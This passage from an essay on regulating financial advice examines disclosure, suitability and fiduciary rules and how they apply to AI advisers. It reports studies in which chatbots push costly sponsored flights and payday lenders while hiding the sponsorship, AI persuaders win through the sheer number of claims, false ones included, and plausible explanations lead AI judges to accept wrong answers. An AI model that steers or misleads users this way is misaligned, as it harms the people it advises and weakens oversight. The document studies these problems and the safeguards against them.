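The Board had good grounds for clearing one employee, but its reasoning is little help to a client. It conceded that some customers might notice a multiplier more easily than a divisor, which is presumably why Hyun asked for the change. The work was also divided between the trader, who wrote an accurate formula, and someone else, who left out the table that would have explained it. An overseer can avoid the problem by requiring the adviser to show, instead of the formula, the payment in money if rates were one, two and three points higher. It then makes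 no difference whether the contract multiplies or divides, though the client would still need to know how likely those rates were.

### Advisers who admit a conflict

Although disclosing an adviser's interests seems simpler, the client still has to work out how far those interests have distorted the advice. Anyone can understand that a salesperson earns more from one product than another, but the salesperson may also behave differently after disclosing this. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both effects with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details.

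The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Those acting as clients estimated how much money was in each of six jars, which held $18.16 on average. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the client a written suggestion. In one group, advisers earned more when the client was accurate, and the client knew this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the more the client overestimated, and clients were told this in only one of those groups.

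| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
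| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

After disclosure, the clients moved about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance, but the advisers raised their suggestions by $4. The clients' average estimate almost exactly matched the true average, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Individual clients made larger errors and earned less, though the fall in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

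Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to compensate because they expected clients to discount their advice. Disclosure may also ease an adviser's conscience, because the client has been warned. As for the clients, people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes another experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Their answers shifted towards the figure, and warning them that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high made no measurable difference.

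The coin jars were an awkward test because almost everyone underestimated their value. Inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, so clients who sensibly discounted it could end up with less accurate estimates. In a second experiment, Cain used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, with 261 participants and fixed pairs of advisers and clients. Advisers with an incentive to push the price up suggested $236,137 on average when they kept the incentive secret and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Honest advisers suggested about $204,500. Clients discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate.

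A direct replication with house prices found the same effect on advisers. The evidence that disclosure harms clients is weaker. Neither the original study nor the replication found much change in clients' estimates, though clients earned less after disclosure when the two sets of results were pooled. Disclosure can also improve advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that it reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that disclosure can make matters worse and that competition for clients may make it unnecessary. Reputation is a weaker check in finance, because a client who never learns whether the advice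 was good can't reliably tell others how good the adviser is.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reject the more favourable laboratory results because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or banker with a conflict of interest is more often sincerely biased, so the client has no lie to detect.

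Disclosing a conflict may also fail to protect the client from it. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four experiments that disclosure lowered people's trust in the advice but could make them worry that refusing it would look like an accusation. This suggests letting the client decide later and in private. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) found in a field experiment that patients learned about their doctors' financial ties from disclosures sent by post, but it cautioned against relying on disclosure to make patients allow for bias in their decisions.

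### The general case against disclosure, and its defenders

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think these problems are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argue that disclosure rules neither inform people nor improve their decisions, and often harm the people they are meant to protect. Lawmakers like the rules for political reasons, firms have little incentive to disclose well, and readers cannot use what they receive. "If disclosure could work, it would be working now," they write in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), pointing out that regulators have tried long and short forms, spoken and written ones, words, numbers, boxes and charts.

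A review in The Regulatory Review objects that the book overreaches by ignoring many cases where disclosure does seem to work. One weakness in the book's argument is that people other than the client can use what is disclosed. Harry Markopolos was not one of Madoff's investors, but he used Madoff's reported returns to show that the strategy was implausible. If P&G had received the bank's valuation of its swap, it could have taken that valuation to a rival dealer. Long technical documents are of little use to most clients, but an analyst, a journalist or a court may find a single number in them that reveals a bad product.

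Financial regulators argued over the same question about AI. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used predictive analytics with their clients. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the resulting conflicts of interest rather than disclose them. The SEC feared that an algorithm could spread conflicted advice to many clients very quickly and exploit each one's psychological biases. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

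In *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Wayne Wang proposes that firms disclose how their AI tools perform, with benchmarks that let clients compare the tools across firms and with advice produced without AI. The SEC's own proposal had defined the technology so broadly that a spreadsheet could count. The Investment Company Institute, a trade body, estimated that it would cost $30 billion over ten years, three times the SEC's figure. Wang also argues that conflicted advice can be better than none. In an Oregon retirement plan without a default investment, brokers' recommendations often improved savers' results despite the brokers' interest in fees.

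The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, answered the objection that an AI model is too opaque for disclosure to work. It argued that a client can understand that the broker earns more from a particular sale without knowing anything about the model, just as a smoker can understand that nicotine is addictive without studying biochemistry. That is right, but knowing that a conflict exists does not help the client work out its size, which was the difficulty in the coin-jar experiment. A firm that trains a model to increase revenue may not know the size either. It could truthfully tell clients that it earns more when they trade more, and still have no idea how many of the model's recommendations would have been different without that incentive. Wang's proposal is more useful here because the firm can measure results.

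### Two attempts at a better rule

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a stricter approach to swaps in March 2011, in a case that Ille Papier-Service, a medium-sized supplier of hygiene products, brought against Deutsche Bank. In 2005 the company had bought a five-year swap on a notional €2 million. It received 3 percent a year and paid 1.5 percent in the first year. After that, each period's rate was the previous period's rate plus three times the amount by which the gap between ten-year and two-year interest rates fell short of a set level. The company's rate could not fall below zero, which limited the bank's loss, but it had no upper limit. The gap narrowed, and in 2007 the company paid about €567,000 to end the swap.

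The lower courts had ruled for the bank, but the Federal Court ordered it to pay about €541,000 in damages for failing in its duties as an adviser. The judges held that, for such a complex and risky product, the bank had to make sure the client knew essentially as much about the risk as it did. The bank also had to disclose that the swap had a negative market value for the client on the first day, of about 4 percent of the notional amount, or €80,000. It had to disclose this because it had advised the client to take one side of a bet while it held the other, and had set the terms in its own favour in a way the client could not see. A bank does not have to warn a client merely that it will make a profit, because the client expects that.

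The judges reached the opposite conclusion from Feikens, who thought P&G and its bank were merely counterparties. Under German law, a bank's recommendation can create an advisory contract even if nobody has signed one. In 2015 the same court extended the duty to disclose the initial value to simpler swaps, except those that hedge a loan from the same bank.

The initial market value is an unusually good thing to disclose. A single figure in euros covers both the price of the product and the adviser's interest in selling it, and a second bank can check it. But the figure depends on the bank's assumptions. According to evidence in the Fonkenell case, changing the assumed volatility of each of the two US Treasury securities by one point changed the value of P&G's swap by $3 million, or 1.5 percent of the notional amount. The Board accepted both sets of assumptions as reasonable. A disclosure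 rule should therefore specify whose assumptions the adviser must use, or require a valuation from someone else.

A duty to bring the client up to the bank's level of knowledge is harder to meet. When the client lacks the bank's expertise, the duty may mean in practice that the bank should not sell the product to clients who cannot learn enough. An AI developer could not literally meet this duty for advice its own staff cannot follow, but it could still tell clients what they might lose and how often similar advice had failed.

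Since January 2018, the European Union has required anyone selling a packaged investment to the public to provide a key information document of no more than three pages. The document gives a risk score from 1 to 7, the total costs, and the possible returns in stressed, unfavourable, moderate and favourable conditions. Every seller must use the same headings and methods so that buyers can compare products.

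The return scenarios soon caused trouble because the original method projected them from returns over the previous five years, which for many funds had been very good. If a fund had grown by about 10 percent a year, with annual volatility of 12 percent, its "unfavourable" scenario, meant to be worse than nine outcomes out of ten, would have shown a gain of roughly 15 percent after five years. With the same volatility but no growth, it would have shown a loss of roughly 30 percent. Investors would therefore have received the most reassuring documents after a long boom. Britain's financial regulator soon let firms add an explanation if they thought the figures were too optimistic.

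The EU changed the method from 2023 so that scenarios for most funds draw on at least ten years of prices. Britain, which had left the EU, replaced the scenario figures with a written description of what could affect returns. The risk of a standard form is that a seller who follows the rules exactly can be obliged to mislead. But the cost figures did not depend on a forecast, and the common format let regulators correct the error for all sellers at once.

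### When an AI system explains its advice

An AI adviser can easily disclose its reasoning, because it can write an explanation for any recommendation. That explanation may not match the computation that produced the recommendation, which matters for monitoring. But even a coherent explanation can do harm when the overseer reads it carefully.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 AI models acting as judges. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

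When answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong ones on average. A plain justification reduced this rate by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 13.8. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques reduced it no more than the plain justification did. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6 percent with a plain justification compared with 23.3 percent without an explanation. They were more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

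Overall accuracy therefore fell only from 58 percent to about 57. In practice it could even rise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the same rejection rates apply. With plain explanations, the judges would make the right decision 85 percent of the time instead of 75, because they would reject far fewer good recommendations. But they would also accept about 35 of the 50 bad ones instead of 29. An overseer who looks only at accuracy would see this as an improvement, even if one bad recommendation costs more than many good ones earn.

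Vague text with no relevant content did not have this effect, and an explanation for a different question made the judges much more suspicious. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they had an explanation, though Luna was misled on a separate set of images. The most effective remedies Cai and colleagues tried were telling the judge to be conservative and making it answer the question itself first. Both helped on average but not for every model. The judges in this experiment were AI systems, so we cannot apply the figures directly to people. Even so, a human overseer who can form an opinion before reading the explanation loses little by doing so.

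People have trouble with a large volume of argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence in the pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

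The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

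These systems had instructions to persuade, which an adviser need not have, and the participants were paid volunteers discussing politics. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a client can sign a contract the same day, before any influence has faded. An overseer could limit an AI adviser to a few claims at a time, each of which the client can check, with the rest in an appendix. The client would still need to check those claims, because the AI system was as persuasive as a coached debater even at human length and speed.

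### Sponsored recommendations

AI advisers can also have commercial interests to disclose. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the company promised to label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the answers. The case is harder when a sponsor's interest affects the answer itself.

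In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel-booking assistant. The operator's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. They recommended it 64 percent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poorer.

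In another test the customer asked to book a particular airline, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus had recommended the expensive flight only 28 percent of the time in the first test, yet it concealed the sponsorship almost every time in the second. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on either advice or disclosure also does well on the other.

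The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may behave differently. The measured rate of concealment also depends on which judge assesses the replies. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and had three AI judges assess the same 1,000 replies. One judge found concealment in 5 percent and the other two in about a third.

Maier and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't need the operator's cooperation. They added a sentence to the customer's request, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent across ten open-weight models, and from 53 percent to zero across two OpenAI models. When the operator's instructions instead told GPT-4o, one of the two OpenAI models, to serve only the customer,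 its rate fell from 45 percent to 26 percent.

The table probably accounts for only part of the reduction, because the request also told the assistant how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, reduced the rate to 2.4 percent. When the assistant was asked to act as an independent travel adviser, the rate was still 20 percent. Customers did best when they set the criterion themselves, which is easy for flights with similar schedules but difficult for a swap or a pension. A table is still useful for a swap or a pension because the client or a second adviser can check it, provided that the assistant has not left out the best option.

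The researchers did not test the table in the scenario that produced their most worrying result. When the operator had asked the assistant to promote payday lenders and a user described being in financial distress, the ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A neutral table of payday lenders might have helped that user find the cheapest loan, but the user may have needed advice not to take one.

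## Match the advice to the client

Disclosure leaves the client to decide what to do with the information. Suitability rules give more of that work to the adviser, who must recommend only what fits the client. An overseer can check the fit without following all the reasoning behind the advice, so suitability rules may work better for AI than disclosure does.

### How the check works

The adviser first finds out what the client's money is for, when the client will need it, what the client owns and owes, and how much the client could lose without serious harm. The adviser must also understand the product, including what it pays in bad conditions and what it costs to exit. The adviser then compares the product with the client's situation.

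Suppose a retired teacher has $200,000 and spends $12,000 of it a year. An AI system recommends putting $180,000 into a note that she cannot sell for five years, and supports this with a 60-page forecast. The remaining $20,000 would last her 20 months. A supervisor at the advice firm can reject the recommendation without reading the forecast, because the note would be unsuitable for her even if the forecast were accurate.

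Passing the check doesn't prove that the advice is good, because a product that fits the client may still be overpriced or based on a wrong forecast. The supervisor also needs an honest account of how much the product can lose, since comparing the client's means with an understated worst case is pointless.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers, divides the duty into three parts in its Rule 2111:

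- Reasonable-basis suitability: the broker must understand the product's risks and rewards, and have good reason to think that it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific suitability: the product must suit this customer, given their age, other investments, finances, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.
- Quantitative suitability: a series of recommended trades must not be excessive, even if each one is suitable on its own.

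The quantitative part covers harm that would not be visible in any single recommendation. If a client with $100,000 pays $500 in costs on each of 40 trades a year, the account must earn 20 percent that year before the client gains anything.

Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has replaced Rule 2111 when brokers advise individuals about their personal finances. It keeps that rule's three parts and adds that brokers may not put their own interests ahead of the customer's. Brokers must weigh costs and consider reasonably available alternatives. Their firms must limit the conflicts of interest that pay creates, and end sales contests and quotas that reward staff for selling particular securities within a set period. A broker choosing between two nearly identical funds could often recommend the more expensive one under the old rule, but now needs a reason other than the commission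 to do so.

The European Union has two tests, and which one applies depends on the service.

| Service | What the firm must ask about | If the answers are unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or portfolio management (suitability) | Knowledge and experience, finances and capacity for loss, objectives and tolerance for risk | The firm must not recommend the product |
| Sale of a complex product without advice (appropriateness) | Knowledge and experience only | The firm must warn the client, who may buy anyway |
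| Sale of a simple product at the client's own request | Nothing | Not applicable |

An appropriateness test therefore checks whether clients can understand the risk, but not whether they should take it. A mathematician with heavy debts could pass the test for a leveraged product that no adviser could properly recommend to her.

### What the Federal Reserve asked of Bankers Trust

The Federal Reserve's December 1994 agreement with Bankers Trust was closer to the European appropriateness test than to full suitability. It covered leveraged derivatives, the kind P&G had bought. The bank had to try to ensure that each client for these contracts could understand their terms and risks. It also had to adopt policies for selecting clients and judging which transactions were appropriate for them, and to give clients clearer information about how the contracts could change in value.

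These were demanding terms for a bank whose clients were mostly large companies, but they would not necessarily have stopped the P&G swap, because P&G's staff could follow the formula. Only a full suitability test would have required the bank to ask whether P&G should take such a risk to save on its borrowing, a question that can be asked without pricing an option.

### Clients whom the rules presume sophisticated

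Suitability rules often protect large clients less. Under Rule 2111, a broker can skip the customer-specific part for institutional clients, including anyone with at least $50 million in assets. To do so, the broker must reasonably believe that the client can evaluate the risks independently, and the client must confirm that it is using its own judgment. In the EU, a firm may assume that a professional client has the necessary knowledge and experience.

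These exemptions can spare a large pension fund, which can hire its own analysts, the time and expense of a full assessment for every trade. But a client's size is at best a rough sign of how much it understands, as British businesses found after 2008. Before then, banks had sold tens of thousands of interest-rate hedging products, many of them to small firms that were taking out loans. Under a typical contract, a hotel or a farm swapped the varying rate on its loan for a fixed one. The Bank of England then cut its rate from 5 percent in early October 2008 to 0.5 percent in March 2009. A business that had fixed its rate at 5.5 percent on £1 million went on paying about £50,000 a year more than it would have at the new rate, and faced a large bill if it tried to leave the contract.

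A fixed rate is meant to stay the same when other rates fall, so the payments alone did not show that the banks had sold the contracts badly. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, reviewed 173 sales to customers it considered unsophisticated. In January 2013 it reported that more than 90 percent broke at least one of its rules, although the sample included many of the more complex cases. Banks had explained exit costs poorly and had failed to check whether customers understood the risk. Some staff had given advice in sales that were officially made without it. Some hedges were also larger than the loan or lasted longer. If a business has a five-year loan of £1 million and a ten-year swap on £1.5 million, anyone can see the mismatch by comparing the two contracts.

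The banks paid about £2.2 billion in redress, but about a third of the sales fell outside the scheme because the customers counted as sophisticated. Under the original test, a business was sophisticated if it met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. A restaurant group with 60 staff and £7 million in turnover would have counted as sophisticated even if nobody there had ever dealt with a swap. The regulator later changed the test so that it would not exclude small businesses with many seasonal workers, and added a limit of £10 million on the total value of a customer's hedges.

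John Swift, a barrister who led an independent review of the scheme, concluded in 2021 that the regulator had been wrong to exclude these customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA in 2013, disagreed and declined to seek more redress. The banks had joined the scheme voluntarily, and a broader one might have meant years of litigation. But the excluded businesses had few ways to pursue their own claims, since English law generally lets only private persons sue for a breach of the regulator's suitability rules.

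In Hong Kong, banks sold a complex product to ordinary savers. More than 30,000 people bought about HK$14 billion of Lehman Brothers "Minibonds", many of them at their local branch. Unlike ordinary bonds, Minibonds paid interest only as long as several well-known companies stayed solvent. Buyers' money went into collateral that included CDOs, and the payments also relied on a swap with Lehman Brothers. When Lehman collapsed in September 2008, the Minibonds failed even though those companies were still solvent.

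Hong Kong already had a suitability rule. A main concern for regulators was whether the sellers had studied the notes properly before judging their risk and whom they suited. Staff who think a product is a safe bond will match it to cautious savers, and the customer's file will look in order. In July 2009, 16 banks agreed to buy back notes from most customers at 60 percent of face value or more, but not from those who had made five or more trades in leveraged or structured products within three years. Under that test, someone who had bought five products without understanding them would count as experienced.

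Presuming that rich clients are sophisticated makes even less sense when nobody can follow the advice, because they can't hire an expert who can.

### Does a fiduciary duty do better?

If several products fit the client, a suitability rule may let the adviser choose the one that pays the adviser best. A fiduciary duty rules this out in principle. Two studies of annuities, which are retirement products sold by insurers, tested whether the duty helps in practice.

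*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, 2019) compared annuity sales in neighbouring counties on either side of American state borders, where clients should be similar. At the time of the study, brokers owed a fiduciary duty only in some states, under judge-made law. Registered investment advisers owe one everywhere, so they served as a control. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or about $2,500 on $100,000 held for ten years, before compounding. The evidence suggested that the duty worked mainly by restraining bad advice, and not simply by raising costs until some firms left the market.

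Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2020) that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. The US Department of Labor then moved to impose a fiduciary standard on brokers who advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent, and insurers offered relatively more low-expense ones. The researchers estimated that investors were better off overall. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

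The border study better isolates the effect of the duty, because a comparison over time can also pick up other market changes. But its sales data came from a single financial firm. Both studies concern conflicts of interest in a product whose fees and returns researchers could measure. A fiduciary duty might likewise discourage an AI system's operator from training it to favour profitable products, but the duty would not correct unintentional mistakes.

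### When a chatbot gives the advice

These duties all fall on a person or a firm. In Britain, a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out certain activities as a business, whatever technology it uses. These activities include making personal recommendations about investments, but not giving general information, known as guidance. The boundary was workable when a person either gave a recommendation or didn't, but a chatbot can move between guidance and recommendation within a single conversation.

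The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to review how AI might change personal finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that about 26 percent of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, while only about 9 percent received traditional regulated advice. Regulated firms complained that the rules kept them from offering support as personal as a chatbot's. Under a scheme called targeted support, they can make recommendations to groups of customers with shared characteristics, but a chatbot can base its answer on everything the user has told it. The strictest duties may therefore push consumers towards chatbots, which owe them no duties.

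Mills recommended that the FCA complete a review of general-purpose AI within three to six months, and then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave the boundary where it is. He also warned that commercial arrangements could complicate the question. A chatbot provider that takes referral fees or payment for placements starts to look like a broker, even if it calls its answers information.

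The FCA's current position, given in October 2026, is that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general-purpose tools to add clear and consistent disclaimers, but the FCA set no deadline. Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments said it would not push for new legislation on AI, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports. But in November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI agents, which apply to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

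Many users do not know which protections apply to financial advice from AI. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44 percent of the younger respondents wrongly thought that financial information from AI was regulated. EconoTimes reports that in a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40 percent knew that they would have no formal route to compensation for investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

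In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) disputes the regulator's view of the law. He argues that the claim that chatbot users receive no regulated advice deserves serious scrutiny, though he concedes that there are real legal complications. He has a point about substance. If a chatbot tells a user to move a particular pension into a particular fund, the user faces the same risk as if a licensed adviser had said it. But the FCA's approach has a practical advantage, because a strict rule might lead providers to block all questions about money, including those from people who would otherwise get no help. Disclaimers are a weak compromise, since they tell users that nobody has checked whether the advice suits them but don't get anyone to check.

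In the United States, a broker who passes on an AI system's recommendation to a retail customer owes the same duties as for any other recommendation. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply whatever technology they use. The law is less clear when a chatbot advises customers without a broker. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those who are paid to advise others about securities, but it excludes genuine publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to newsletters that gave readers impersonal advice. A chatbot that bases its advice on the user's bank statements seems less likely to qualify. The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive analytics would not have settled whether such a chatbot counts as an investment adviser, even if it had been adopted, because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers.

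Banking supervision has a similar gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology was too new and changing too fast.

The issue is more pressing when AI systems act as well as advise. An agent that moves a client's savings every day makes thousands of small decisions, and Mills doubts that a single consent at the start can cover them all. FINRA's quantitative test is a starting point, because a supervisor can add up the costs and risks of the whole series. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk, quoted in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, wants firms to have "auditable suitability logic". For example, a firm could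 write down the client's limits in advance and have ordinary software block any action that breaks them. An auditor could then inspect the limits without understanding how the agent chose its trades.

### Can clients judge the fit themselves?

If nobody owes the duty, clients must judge for themselves whether the advice fits. An experiment with 285 American adults suggests that clients' impressions of advice depend partly on things unrelated to fit. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote eight stories about people facing financial decisions, such as whether to pay off debt or buy travel insurance. For each story, they prepared three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation, written in the style of a neutral AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum.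 Each participant rated four pieces of advice on ten scales. A third of the participants saw correct labels for the source, a third saw no labels and a third saw false ones.

Participants rated the planner's version above the AI version on nine of the ten scales. Without labels, the largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Yet both versions gave the same person the same recommendation for the same reasons, so they fitted equally well. A client's feeling that advice suits them is therefore a poor substitute for a suitability check.

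Labels had a smaller effect. AI-style advice with a false label scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on both fit and overall quality than the same advice without a label. Kapadia and colleagues conclude that inaccurate labels can distort people's trust. But a correct AI label also raised the score for fit, by 0.40, so having any label may account for much of the increase in fit. The experiment did not test the kind of disclaimer the FCA wants.

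A month later, the same researchers published a longer analysis in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026). It appears to cover the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that an "expert" label made people think the source knew more, whoever had written the text. Participants worried more about safety when the stakes were high, and less when an established financial principle could settle the question. They also preferred the planner's style when they saw all three versions side by side without labels.

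The participants judged advice for fictional people and had no money at stake. A chatbot wrote the AI version and the researchers then wrote the other two by hand, so the results concern writing style, not the quality of AI advice. An AI system can easily copy a planner's style, and clients would probably then trust it more even if its advice were no better.

### Test whether the overseer understands

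The Minibond sellers did not understand the product themselves. Signed forms do little to prevent this, because people can sign for things they don't understand. An examiner who questions them will learn more about what they understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose such examinations, which they call comprehension audits, for companies that develop advanced AI. At these companies, AI systems write most of the new code, and staff may approve work they have barely read.

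Auditors from outside the team, and preferably from outside the company, first spend months learning how it works. They follow its research and choose a piece of work to examine, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model. They may choose at random or in response to a warning sign, such as human reviewers leaving fewer comments. They study the work before telling anyone, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team cannot cram.

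The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. Between them, the team members present must be able to answer questions on every important aspect, though the required depth varies.

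| Tier | Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results | Good knowledge and proper care |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model, the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry generally knows |

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals should face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

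A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If the team does not understand a quarter of its work, the chance that 17 random audits all miss this is less than 1 percent (0.75^17). But if the team does not understand a tenth of its work, all 17 audits will miss the problem about one time in six. These figures assume that the auditors never pass someone who is bluffing.

Bodkin and colleagues offer some evidence that human attention is declining. In open-source AI projects, the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Reviewers may be commenting less because the code is cleaner, so the figures do not prove that they understand less. The paper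 also cites randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who found that programmers learning a new tool understood it less well if they used AI.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and the grading rules are untested. The auditors may also depend on the company they examine for income or access. Appointing them from outside would reduce this dependence, but few people have the necessary expertise.

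The same method could work for the recipients of advice. If the trustees of a pension fund wanted to follow an AI system's recommendation, an examiner could ask them, with the system switched off, what the recommendation is meant to achieve, which facts about the fund it relies on, how much the fund could lose and what would make them reverse the decision. The trustees would need to understand the fund's needs and possible losses deeply and be familiar with the evidence for the recommendation, but they would not have to explain the system's internal computations.

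STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already adopted a simpler version. Every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting must come with a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule does not ban AI, and it takes reviewers much less time than an interview. But an author can rehearse a video or read out an explanation that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A short live conversation about a random sample of papers would be harder to fake.

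### If no human can follow the work

An obvious objection is that these tests must eventually fail. If AI systems produce work that no human can understand, even the most diligent team will not pass its audit, and the company will have to stop using the work or drop the test.

Bodkin and colleagues answer that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They also don't require teams to explain the inside of a model, which nobody fully understands today. If a team cannot explain even the design of its own system, they think the audit should stop the work unless there is a strong safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe without human oversight. On this view, many failed audits would be a useful warning rather than a fault in the method.

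That is a reasonable answer for a company that is willing to stop, but a company worried about its competitors will be tempted to lower the pass mark instead. This could happen in the limited tier, where the standard is whatever the industry generally knows. As AI takes over more of the work, a team could pass with less and less understanding. The requirements for deep understanding do not have this weakness, as long as nobody moves subjects into the limited tier.

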